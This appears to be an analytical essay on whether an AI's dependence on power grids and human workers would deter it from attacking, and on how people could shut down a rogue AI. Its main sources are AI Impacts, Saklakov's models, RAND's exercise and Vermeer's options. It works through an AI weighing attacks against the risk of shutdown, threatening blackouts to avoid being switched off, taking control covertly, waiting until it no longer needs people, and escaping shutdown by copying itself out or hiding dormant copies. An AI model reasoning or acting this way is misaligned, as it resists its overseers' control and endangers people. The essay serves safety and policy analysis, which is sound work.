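An AI that still needed people to repair its power supply would have a reason not to kill them. AI Impacts makes this point in an essay called "A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself". (TAI is transformative AI, which would change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.) The essay responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful enough AI would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead within the same second. AI Impacts answers that both sides can lose a conflict, because if everyone dropped dead, the grid would fail and the AI would soon stop running.

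The same reasoning can apply to lesser attacks on infrastructure or people:

1. The AI has goals that reach far into the future.
2. It has to keep running to achieve them.
3. The attack would destroy infrastructure, or kill people, that it needs in order to run.
4. It knows this.
5. Therefore, it will not attack.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the AI also expects to do better by not attacking. A soldier may know that an assault will probably kill him and take part anyway, because he expects to die whatever he does or cares more about destroying the target than about surviving.

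### A model of the choice

A simple model can make this comparison explicit. An attack pays, from the AI's point of view, if

pV + D > W

where

- p is the chance that the AI keeps running after the attack
- V is the value to the AI of what it could then achieve
- D is the value to the AI of the damage itself
- W is the value to the AI of not attacking.

Suppose p is 0.05, V is 100 and D is 0. Attacking is then worth 0.05 × 100 = 5. An AI that expected 20 from cooperating would do better not to attack. But if its developers were about to replace it and it expected only 2 from cooperating, attacking would be the better choice, despite a 95% chance of disabling itself.

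These numbers are illustrative, and nobody can measure such quantities for a real AI system. The model is useful mainly for working out which quantity each objection to the argument would change.

Dependence on infrastructure lowers p, but so does the risk of getting caught. Suppose an AI attacked a foreign power grid, and there was a 90% chance that its own electricity supply would hold but also a 90% chance that people would identify it and switch it off. If these chances were independent, p would be 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The AI would have good reason to hold back, mostly because people would probably switch it off and hardly at all because it needed the foreign grid.

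The value of not attacking, W, depends heavily on how long the AI expects people to leave it running. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that earns a reward r in every period it runs. In each period, people switch it off with a fixed probability s. In Saklakov's main example, the AI is far-sighted and values a reward one period away at 99% of a reward now. If it never attacks, its expected total is

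W = r / (1 − 0.99(1 − s))

With a 1% chance of shutdown per period, W is about 50r. An AI that had permanently removed this risk would expect 99r from the next period onwards. On these figures, the AI would gain from attacking even if it lost almost 49r by doing so. Saklakov therefore concludes that even a modest risk of shutdown creates a strong incentive to attack.

However, Saklakov assumes that an attack always succeeds, which removes the problem of dependence. If the AI has a probability p of still running afterwards, and the attack has no other downside, the AI gains only when p × 99r is greater than W. The table shows how large p would have to be.

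| Chance of shutdown per period | Value of not attacking | Chance of running on that would make an attack pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91r | Above 92% |
| 1% | 50r | Above 51% |
| 10% | 9.2r | Above 9% |
| 50% | 2.0r | Above 2% |

An AI that depends on people therefore has a strong reason not to attack if it faces little risk of shutdown, but almost nothing to lose by attacking if it expects people to switch it off soon. Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is a partial parallel. Many of Japan's leaders doubted they could win a long war, but an American oil embargo had made waiting look worse.

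An AI's attitude to risk matters too. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* considers a risk-neutral AI, which values twice the resources exactly twice as much. If it had a 50% chance of taking over the universe, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to make cooperation the better choice. The AI might also doubt that they would keep their promise.

A risk-averse AI would cooperate in exchange for far less than a risk-neutral one. Suppose it valued resources by their square root, so that 100 units were worth 10 to it. A 5% chance of 100 units would then be worth 0.5, the same as a guaranteed 0.25 units. This AI would cooperate if offered 2 units, whereas the risk-neutral AI in the first example would attack. A developer who could train AI systems to be this risk-averse would strengthen the deterrent without changing the power grid.

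### Attackers that do not need to survive

D is large for a person who uses AI to attack a power grid, because the damage is the aim. The AI's dependence on the grid is irrelevant, although the attacker may depend on the victim in other ways. The political scientist Joseph Nye uses "entanglement" to mean interdependence that makes a successful attack harm the attacker as well as the victim. For example, a country that sells goods to the United States would lose customers if it wrecked the American economy.

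Nye thinks that major states are more likely to be entangled than many non-state attackers. This is mildly reassuring, since major states also have the most resources for a large attack. But entanglement has failed to prevent war before, as in 1914, when Europe's main trading partners fought each other. A government might also build an AI to ignore its own survival. The automatic retaliation that Dubber and Lazar describe would work only if the AI carried it out whatever the consequences for itself.

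An AI working on a short task may not care about surviving either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been trying mainly to learn how a test was scored. If such an agent could finish its task by doing something that also caused a blackout, finishing the task would be its D, and losing power the next week would not count against the plan.

AI Impacts accepts that its argument does not cover AI systems without long-term goals. It replies that these systems would also have less reason to seek power or kill everyone, because they would have no long-term use for the resources they would gain. This is a good reply about extinction, which would probably take a long and deliberate effort, but it is much weaker for smaller disasters, which an AI could cause as a side effect of a narrow task.

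Even an AI with a long-term goal may not need to keep running. Suppose a badly specified AI wanted to minimise carbon emissions over the next century. If it permanently destroyed the world's industry, emissions would stay low after the AI stopped running. AI Impacts notes that some people choose to kill others and themselves. It considers an AI that did the same a real problem, though a smaller one than an AI that kills to gain power.

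Saklakov gives a theoretical reason to think such goals are unusual, building on a 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues. The theorem covers a broad class of simplified decision problems. For most possible goals in those problems, the best strategy avoids shutdown, because an agent that has stopped has no further options. This supports the idea that AI systems would often want to keep running, but it does not show how often training produces exceptions, because AI companies do not choose goals at random.

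An AI could also value destruction because it weakens competitors. The online essay *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. Destroying chip factories would remove that danger. In the earlier example, adding a D of 20 would raise the value of attacking from 5 to 25, more than a W of 20. However, an AI that disabled itself in the attack would gain from this only if it preferred a world without powerful AI to one ruled by a rival.

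A malfunctioning AI makes no comparison, so no value of W would stop it. An AI system controlling a power grid could accidentally cut off its own electricity, much as one of AWS's own programs cut off access to a database that AWS needed in October 2025.

### Targets the AI does not need

Even an AI that badly wanted to survive could attack many things without putting itself at risk. Closing every hospital in a region might kill thousands of people, but the data centres there would keep running. Some of their technicians might die or stay at home to look after relatives, which would inconvenience the AI but not endanger it. For attacks like this one, p is close to 1 unless people find out who is responsible.

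Payment systems are a less clear case. A data centre would keep running if local shops could not take cards, but its owner has to pay for electricity, diesel and staff. If payments failed for months, suppliers might stop delivering. The AI would therefore also need a working payment system, though it could tolerate a failure for longer than a family that needed to buy food.

An attack on a power grid would not directly disable an AI that runs on a different grid. An AI running in Oregon, for example, does not need the grid in Texas or on another continent. It could still be affected indirectly if a blackout there stopped a factory that made its spare parts, but existing chips can last for years. An AI with copies in several regions could also attack a grid that powered some of them, if it was willing to lose those copies.

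Dependence also does not protect everyone equally. In the debate with Cotra, Lee guessed that a society run by an AI would still need tens of millions of human workers, while Cotra suggested that thousands might be enough. Even 20 million people would be only about one in 400 worldwide. But these workers would need farmers, doctors and builders, so an AI might indirectly depend on many more people. Still, *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) points out that an AI depends on some humans more than on others. An AI that needed chip engineers in Taiwan would have no similar reason to protect people in a country that supplied nothing to the chip industry.

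An AI attacker would often struggle to harm only people it doesn't need. A contagious disease would also spread to chip engineers, and a nuclear war would cut off trade that chip plants rely on. Attacks that kill a large share of humanity are therefore much more likely to disable the AI than attacks on one city, though both could kill huge numbers of people.

The AI might also expect to recover from an attack that did disable it. If people didn't know that the AI had caused a blackout, they might repair the grid and restart the AI from its stored weights within a few days. An attack that destroyed dozens of large transformers, or killed the people who could replace them, would be much harder to recover from.

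### Threats and takeovers that leave the power on

An AI could gain from being able to destroy infrastructure even if it never did so. It might, for example, threaten to black out a country unless its developers left it running. If they gave in, the grid and the AI would both survive. A successful threat changes W because the AI achieves more of its goals without attacking.

If an AI that depends on the grid threatened to attack it, the threat would be most believable when people were most determined to shut the AI down. With the earlier numbers, carrying out the threat would be worth 5 to the AI. If people refused its demand but left it running on terms worth 20, it would do better to back down, so they might decide it was bluffing. If they refused and were about to switch it off for good, backing down would be worth 0, so it would do better to carry out the threat. The AI could also take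 steps that merely risked a blackout, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance.

A threat against a distant grid would be easier to believe, because the AI could carry it out and keep running. It could also demonstrate its ability with a small attack first.

An AI could also take control of a society without damaging its infrastructure. If it secretly controlled a government or a large company, it would need the power stations to keep working, so it would have a reason to avoid damaging them and could let the staff carry on as usual. This dependence would not give it a reason to leave people in charge.

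AI Impacts considers a version of this in which the AI enslaves or persuades the workers it needs until it learns to do their jobs. It replies that this would be much harder than winning over a small group of the AI's own choosing, because the AI would need the cooperation of all the relevant people, who are spread around the world and probably differ in their politics. That may be true of an open takeover, which could lead to strikes or sabotage. A hidden takeover might not need much persuasion, because these people already do the work for wages, and a technician who replaces a pump seldom knows who ultimately wants the data centre to stay open.

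*The AI apocalypse myth*, an online post, describes AI and humanity as living in symbiosis. It argues that only a suicidal AI would exterminate people, and that most other AI systems would help people fight it. One reader objected that people might survive as slaves or livestock, which would also be a catastrophe. The symbiosis argument gives an AI a reason to keep enough people alive and working, but does little to show how it would treat them.

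### Misjudging what it needs

The AI's decision depends on its estimate of p, the chance that it keeps running after an attack, and that estimate may be wrong. Suppose p is actually 5%, but the AI believes it is 50%. It would value the attack at 50 rather than 5, and so would choose it over cooperating, which is worth 20. The attack would harm people and probably disable the AI.

In complex infrastructure, it is easy to cut off something you depend on by mistake. Even the experts running the Texas grid in 2021 cut power to gas facilities that supplied the grid's own power stations. An AI might likewise know that it needs electricity and gas but overlook a small coolant supplier or a technician who knows how to restart a particular pump.

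AI Impacts argues that an AI could perhaps work out how to run its whole supply chain, but could not be confident of doing so without trying. If it killed everyone before testing itself, it would be risking its future on skills it had never used.

The risk of disabling itself is a good reason for a cautious AI not to attack, but it offers no protection against an overconfident one. Many discussions of AI takeover leave out such misjudgements. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, for instance, assumes that an AI attempts a takeover only if it sees a realistic chance of success, and that it judges that chance reasonably accurately, though the essay allows for relaxing both assumptions. The assumptions are reasonable for studying the most capable AI systems, which are also the least likely to overlook their need for electricity. A less capable AI could still misjudge its chances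 and do serious damage.

The errors also do not cancel out, because an AI that underestimates p does nothing, while one that overestimates it may attack. If 1,000 different AI systems each had a 0.1% chance of making a serious overestimate, and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one such error would be about 63%. Copies of the same model would tend to make the same error, so among 1,000 copies a serious overestimate would be less likely to occur at all, but more likely to occur in many of them at once.

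*The AI apocalypse myth* suggests that other AI systems would stop the mistaken one. They would have a reason to if they depended on the same infrastructure and understood the danger. They would also have to act quickly, since a blackout like the one in Spain and Portugal can spread in less than half a minute.

### Building substitutes first

An AI that understood its dependence would have another option, which is to wait until it no longer needed people. This would raise p. Suppose that after some years it could have its own robots, power stations and chip plants, and that p would then be 0.9. Let q be the chance that it reached that point without people discovering its intentions and switching it off. The plan would be worth

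q × 0.9 × 100 = 90q

ignoring anything the AI gained in the meantime.

If q were 0.5, waiting to attack would be worth 45, compared with 20 for permanent cooperation and 5 for attacking now. If q were 0.1, waiting would be worth only 9, and permanent cooperation would be the best choice. Waiting beats cooperation only if q is above about 0.22. The AI's dependence on infrastructure would therefore give people lasting protection mainly if they were likely to notice its preparations.

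AI Impacts thinks people would notice if an AI were becoming able to survive without human-run infrastructure. It may be very hard to tell whether a superintelligent AI is lying about its goals, but much easier to tell whether it is making semiconductors or maintaining its own electricity grid. People might even ask an AI to test whether it could rebuild itself from raw materials, though AI Impacts regards this as an obviously dangerous request.

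This reply is convincing about a secret chip plant but less so about an open one, because people may build the substitutes for human workers themselves. Companies already want robots that can repair machines, power stations that can run with few staff and chip plants that need fewer experts. An AI that planned to betray them would only have to help, and inspecting the robots would not reveal its intentions. One commenter on *The AI apocalypse myth* compared this to Uber, which needed human drivers to make money while it tried to replace them with driverless cars. The drivers kept driving despite Uber's plans.

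A commenter critical of the AI Impacts essay accepts that a power-seeking AI would need people for some time, but thinks the interesting question is how long. The commenter argues that the essay overstates the difficulties because its author never tried to imagine being an AI that wanted to solve them, and so missed obvious partial solutions. An AI could stockpile spare parts or arrange for a data centre to have its own solar panels, which would shorten the time it depends on people but not end that dependence at once.

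If the AI's dependence is temporary, the peace it supports may be too. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* describes this as a commitment problem, in which one side would benefit from making a promise but cannot guarantee that it will keep it. An AI might gain from cooperating while it needs people, and gain from breaking the agreement once it doesn't. People who foresaw this might halt the AI while they still could. If the AI expected them to, its W would be lower, which would make an early attack more attractive.

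Saklakov similarly finds that peace can last if the AI would lose by attacking. If it would lose nothing, and both sides know this, at least one side would do better by acting first, so no peaceful equilibrium is stable. The AI's dependence on infrastructure helps to preserve peace by giving it something to lose, but that effect weakens as robots improve.

These models probably make the outcome look more mechanical than it would be. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) criticises a model in which people and an AI each get one turn and can only attack or surrender. In reality, they would interact many times, and people could show that they were willing to cooperate. That might raise W by giving the AI grounds to expect fair treatment. But according to the paper, developers currently cannot see what their AI systems value, and the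 systems have no reason to believe that people are looking after their interests and no recourse if people break an agreement.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The idea that an attacker would destroy itself resembles mutual assured destruction, which many people credit with preventing nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each country could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, for example with missiles from submarines, so neither could expect to survive a war it started.

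An AI's dependence on data centres has one advantage over deterrence by threat of retaliation, because a data centre with no electricity stops whatever anyone decides. Retaliation requires a decision, and an attacker might gamble that a government whose country already lay in ruins would not kill millions of people in another, since it would gain little by doing so.

In most other ways, dependence is a weaker deterrent than the threat of nuclear retaliation. It protects only the things an AI needs, whereas a nuclear power can threaten to retaliate for an attack on any target, including an ally. An AI can also copy itself somewhere safer, which a country cannot do. And two nuclear powers can keep each other vulnerable for decades by maintaining their weapons, but an AI's dependence could shrink as companies install more robots.

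The destruction would not be mutual, either, because most people could survive without AI, while today's AI systems could not last long without people. *The AI apocalypse myth* presents this imbalance as a reason for AI systems to cooperate. But people could also tolerate the losses from switching off an AI they distrusted, and an AI that knew this could never feel as secure as a country with missiles hidden at sea. As the shutdown table shows, an AI with little security has less reason to refrain from attacking.

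The theory of nuclear winter is a closer parallel to an AI that wrecks its own power supply, because in both cases the attack itself harms the attacker. Robock and Toon (2012), in *Self-assured destruction*, argue that a large nuclear attack could be suicidal even if the other side never fired back. Smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world, including the attacker's own. The paper cites estimates that a much smaller war, in which India and Pakistan each exploded 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs, would cut farm production in parts of the United States and China by about 20% for four years.

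This prospect has not restrained nuclear planners much. Robock and Toon complained that military planners treated the environmental effects as collateral damage. The Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* reports that scientists are divided about the effects, and that institutions with an interest in nuclear weapons have substantial influence over policy. People who doubt that their own attack would starve them have no reason to change their plans. Neither would an AI that doubted its dependence on the grid, even if it did depend on it.

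Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied how AI models respond to nuclear threats by having three of them (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of opposing countries in simulated nuclear crises. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply. Conflict came faster when both sides' threats were highly credible. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under severe pressure, although the models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

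Payne's results do not show how an AI would respond to a real danger to its own power supply, because the models were playing characters and losing had no consequences for them. An opponent's threats may also have provoked some of the escalation, whereas any restraint from depending on infrastructure would not come from such threats. But the results are evidence against assuming that an AI will become more careful simply because a conflict becomes more dangerous.

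### Which attacks dependence deters

The table below applies to an AI that wants to keep running, still needs people and understands what it needs. It covers only the effect of dependence, not other reasons an AI might avoid some of these attacks, such as fear of getting caught. Dependence would not deter a person who used the AI as a weapon and did not care what happened to it, and it could not prevent a malfunction.

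| Attack | What the AI would lose | Does dependence deter it? |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in or outage at one company | Usually nothing it needs | No |
| Failure of all hospitals in a region | Some workers, without stopping its data centres | Hardly |
| Months-long failure of payments | Deliveries and staff, as bills went unpaid | Partly |
| Blackout on a grid it does not use | Perhaps some suppliers | Hardly |
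| Blackout on its own grid for hours or days | Running time, if backup power ran out | Partly, because people might restart it |
| Destruction of its own grid for months | Power, unless it had another supply or copies elsewhere | Strongly |
| Threat to cause a blackout | Nothing, if people gave in | No, but people might think it was bluffing |
| Takeover that keeps people working | Nothing, unless workers resisted | No |
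| Pandemic or nuclear war that kills a large share of humanity | Many of the people who maintain it and make its parts | Strongly, until robots could replace them |
| Extinction of humanity | All human labour | Very strongly, until it was self-sufficient |

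## Can people use this dependence to stop an AI system?

An AI's dependence on electricity and data centres can deter it from attacking if it wants to keep running. It also lets people stop the AI, whatever it wants, by switching off the power or the data centres. The agents that attacked Hugging Face may not have cared whether they kept running, but cutting the power to their chips would still have stopped them. A shutdown also works on an AI that has malfunctioned or misjudged what it needs.

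Deterrence works without people having to do anything at the time, whereas switching an AI off requires them to notice the danger, find the machines and act. The prospect of a shutdown can also weaken deterrence, as in Saklakov's model, unless the AI expects people to leave it running as long as it behaves.

### What a shutdown requires

People can stop an AI system only if they know where it is running, have authority over the site, act before it does its damage or moves elsewhere, and can cope with the effects of shutting it down. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the common reply to worries about AI, that anyone can switch off a computer, assumes many of these conditions are met. The paper accepts that the reply is often right about a model on known machines. But stopping one machine may not stop the process it is part of. If an AI has already paid a courier or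 sent a factory its instructions, the work may continue after the AI stops.

It is often unclear who has the authority to stop an AI system. An electricity company can physically disconnect a data centre, but the behaviour of an AI model there may not give it the legal right to do so. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of who may halt AI agents, notes that even this bill did not expressly require controls in the processors or over the power supply.

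An attacker could also use a shutdown control to stop a system that people need. *The Law of Stop* therefore recommends checking who sent a stop command and whether that person has the authority to give it. These checks should work independently of the AI agent, which might otherwise block the command.

Even an operator with clear authority to stop an AI system may not act quickly. The intrusion at Hugging Face apparently lasted several days, although OpenAI was running the agents and was entitled to stop them.

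### From one data centre to unknown machines

An AI system that runs in one company's data centre is the easiest to stop, because the company knows where the chips are and can disconnect them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the technology for various ways of restricting AI. It identifies no technological obstacle to monitoring or restricting AI at the level of a data centre.

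The order of the steps matters, though. If staff cut only the grid connection, backup generators could keep the site running for 12 hours or more. In that time, an AI the size of Llama 3 could send out 13 complete copies of itself over a one-gigabit connection. If staff disconnected the network first, the AI could not send any copies, and staff could then shut down the generators and the chips.

Copies of an AI spread across several cloud providers are harder to stop. Vox notes that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in multiple data centres. A developer can manage this while it controls every copy. But if an AI stole its own weights and rented computers from several providers under false names, each provider could shut down only its own machines, and would first have to work out which customer was the AI. Providers abroad might also wait for an order from their own government.

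Every provider hosting copies of an AI system would have to stop them all, because a single surviving copy could rent new machines and start again. If five providers each had an independent 90% chance of finding and stopping every copy on their machines within a day, the chance that all five would succeed would be 0.9⁵, or 59%. With ten providers, it would fall to 35%.

Copies on unknown machines around the world are the hardest to stop, because even the machines' owners may not know the AI is there. Barnett and his co-authors gave controls on consumer computers their lowest rating for readiness, which means no working prototypes exist and important details are undecided. They warn that if a model's weights spread widely, controlling it could become impossible.

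Even then, the AI's need for chips would restrict it somewhat, since a large model runs very slowly when split among home computers. But a small model would not have this problem, and a large one might run undetected on a company's servers.

A copy of the AI can also sit on a disk without running, which uses no computing power and is hard to notice. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* therefore treats stopping the AI's activity and eliminating the threat as separate tasks. If people restored the networks before removing these dormant copies, the AI could start again.

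### RAND's exercise with a rogue AI

RAND ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency to explore how officials might respond to an AI that had already spread this far. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs over two months, starting in spring 2025. Participants played the US president's most senior national security advisers, and a facilitator led the meeting as the National Security Advisor.

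Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, and analysts from RAND and other organisations filled the rest. One group consisted of 11 officials, while another had one official and 11 analysts.

The exercise began with a fictional cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. They had no known motive and did not communicate.

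Participants most wanted to know who had launched the attack, because the best response depended on the attacker. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. Mobilising against China while asking for its close cooperation would be very hard.

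They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever the attacker was. These included isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles.

Participants were much less confident about shutting down the robots, vehicles and utilities under attack. In all four runs, they doubted that the United States could do this on a wide scale. They preferred to shut down only the riskiest systems, but did not know which those were or how to shut them down. The government would need help from the companies that make and operate the machines, some of which are abroad. Some participants thought the off switches would have to be physical parts of the machines, since an attacker might already control the software.

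Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread as far as it had in the second half. They discussed counterattacks ranging from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the phone and internet connections needed to organise them.

An exercise like this can show what officials would ask for and where they would disagree, but not whether their plans would work, because nobody disconnected a real data centre and no AI tried to get around the plans. The participants were pessimistic partly because RAND had decided in advance that the agents would spread around the world. Smith and his colleagues describe their findings as an initial view and plan to run the scenario again with better-developed options. The participants' support for isolating data centres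 is nevertheless useful evidence of what officials might agree to early on, while they are still arguing about who is responsible.

### Three options for an AI that has spread worldwide

Michael Vermeer, who worked on the exercise, examined some of the more drastic options separately in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He considered an AI that has spread across the world, or soon will, and is about to cause a catastrophe. He looked for measures that could work globally and that the United States could perhaps take quickly and alone.

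The most destructive method is an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons exploded in space. The pulse creates sudden high voltages in wires on the ground. At its strongest, about 50,000 volts per metre, it would induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long, which could destroy small electronic parts. But a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field tenfold, so the same wire inside would receive 50 volts. Vermeer thinks large computing sites may be especially well shielded.

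Each nuclear explosion would produce a strong electromagnetic pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. Other nuclear powers would probably mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and might retaliate. The pulses could also wreck power grids, so they might harm people more than an AI running on shielded machines. Vermeer concludes that using such pulses against an AI may not be viable.

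Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, and could stop copies of the AI from spreading or coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- The largest networks could stop telling each other which addresses they can reach, which would make most of the internet unreachable. The US government would need control of nearly all these networks at once, and most are probably based abroad.
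- The operators of the internet's central directory, which translates website names into numerical addresses, could shut it down. Nine of the 12 operators are based in the United States and the others in friendly countries. Most lookups would fail after about a day, as stored copies of the directory expired, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
- Crews could disconnect the buildings where networks meet and the cables under the sea. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest buildings and the most important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private cables would still carry some.

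All three measures would disrupt banking, traffic control and other essential services. At best they would contain the AI, and people would then have to find and remove its copies without using the internet. Vermeer doubts that any of the three would fully work against a capable AI.

The remaining option is to fight the AI with specialised AI tools. One type, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would copy itself onto computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed. This would presumably slow down the work of the computers' owners too. Another type, a hunter/killer AI, would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them. It could run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever computers it could find. But the restrictions that kept the hunter/killer under human control might also make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI. Vermeer considers such tools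 highly speculative, but more promising than an electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop an AI that has spread worldwide, which makes prevention and advance planning more important. His preliminary study deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, so this conclusion does not apply to an AI at a few known sites. In that case, he thinks cutting the power would probably be a better choice than an electromagnetic pulse.

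### The cost of a wide shutdown

People need much of the same infrastructure as the AI, so a wide shutdown would harm them too, perhaps before it stopped the AI. If a government blacked out a region to stop one data centre, homes would lose power immediately, but the data centre could keep running on its own generators or gas turbines.

The AI could also run on far less power than the people around it use. One copy on an eight-chip server needs up to 10 kilowatts, about as much as eight average American homes. If the server were hidden among a million homes, cutting off its grid power could mean cutting off all of them, even though it would use less than 0.001% as much power as they do.

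*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* proposes matching the response to the danger. The mildest measures are closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. More serious incidents would justify shutting down networks and denying the AI computing power. Only a threat to humanity's survival would justify shutting down electricity and industrial production, because the shutdown itself could be a catastrophe. The paper warns that losing electricity could affect life support equipment.

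A shutdown saves lives overall if

qH > C

where

- q is the chance that the shutdown stops the AI
- H is the number of people the AI would otherwise kill
- C is the number of people the shutdown would kill.

Suppose a regional blackout would kill 500 people and had a 20% chance of stopping an AI that would otherwise kill 10,000. On average, it would save 2,000 lives, more than the 500 lost. But if officials thought there was only a 10% chance that an AI was behind the attack, the chance that the blackout would stop one would fall to 2%, and it would save only 200 lives on average. These numbers are invented, but they show why the participants in RAND's exercise cared so much about identifying the attacker. Past blackouts have killed dozens or hundreds of people, so officials would have good reason to hesitate, and the AI could use the delay to spread.

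Preparation can lower C. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* recommends more resilient supplies of food, medicine and electricity, so that people could survive a shutdown and officials would be more willing to order one. It adds that this might deter an AI from trying to take over. These measures would also help in an ordinary blackout, which makes them easier to justify to people who think a rogue AI is unlikely.

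For accidents, the paper recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading in a falling stock market. These could stop a group of AI agents interacting faster than people could follow, and would be easy to reset. For an AI trying to evade control, it instead recommends a planned series of increasingly severe measures. People would have to authorise these measures and keep them in place until they had removed the threat.

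In the long run, C may rise as hospitals, banks and governments come to rely on AI systems. If doctors used an AI model to read scans, for example, withdrawing it would delay treatment even if the hospital still had power. People might then leave a dangerous system running because they could no longer manage without it.

### Using the power supply for oversight

Governments could make a narrow shutdown easier by setting conditions on a data centre's electricity supply. A large data centre needs land, transformers and usually a grid connection, so its owner has to deal with public authorities long before it opens. As a condition of connecting the site, the authorities could require the owner to report who uses it and to show that its shutdown procedures work. They could also ask which computers serve hospitals or emergency services, so that in a crisis they could cut off an AI model without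 cutting off access to patients' records.

Electricity companies already set conditions of this kind for other reasons. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public electricity company, has a special tariff for cryptocurrency mining that lets it require miners to reduce their demand to 5% of their recent peak at two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. The tariff is meant to protect the grid, but it shows that a power company can treat one use of computers differently from others and agree in advance when that use must be cut back.

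An electricity company has no expertise in judging whether an AI model is dangerous, so another authority would have to decide when to use the switch. That authority could abuse this power, for example by demanding to know who was using AI or by cutting off a political opponent. The power would need clear legal limits and independent review.

Oversight through the grid works best for the largest sites, because a 5-gigawatt data centre is hard to hide, while a single server uses too little electricity to attract attention. Companies can also avoid this oversight by moving abroad, dividing their computing among many smaller sites or generating their own power. Rules that applied only to grid connections might encourage more companies to burn gas on site, where the authorities would have less control.

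Tracking AI chips could fill some of these gaps, since a site needs them wherever it gets its power. Barnett and his co-authors think authorities could already track shipments through manufacturers and distributors, and they urge governments to start soon because tracking will only get harder. Chips that report their own location would be more useful after a sale or theft, but that technology is at an early stage.

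### Threats between states

States could also use the vulnerability of data centres against each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country tried to build an AI powerful enough to dominate the others, or seemed likely to lose control of one, its rivals would sabotage the project. Knowing this, the country would not try. The threat is meant to deter the people building an AI, before the AI can spread.

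The sabotage would start with spying and secret interference, such as hacking that spoiled the model's training. If that failed, a rival could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or a nearby power station and, as a last resort, bomb them. Hendrycks and his co-authors think bombing would probably be unnecessary.

They argue that this kind of deterrence already exists by default, because a large data centre is hard to protect. Building one underground could take three to five times as long as building it on the surface and would cost much more. An underground centre would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

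The threat would work only if rivals could tell which projects were dangerous, but a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Rivals who guessed wrong might attack a harmless site and start a war. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore recommend inspections, clear warnings about what would provoke an attack, and building large data centres far from cities. The distance would protect residents from a physical attack, but they could still lose power if the site shared a power station with their city.

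*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) favours making the AI industry more resilient, which would protect the people and businesses that rely on AI against a foreign attack. This conflicts with a strategy that relies on keeping data centres vulnerable, because backup power and copies at distant sites would also make it harder for a government to stop a rogue AI running on the same system. Operators could get the benefit with less of the risk by protecting a site from outsiders while keeping manual switches inside it that no software can override.
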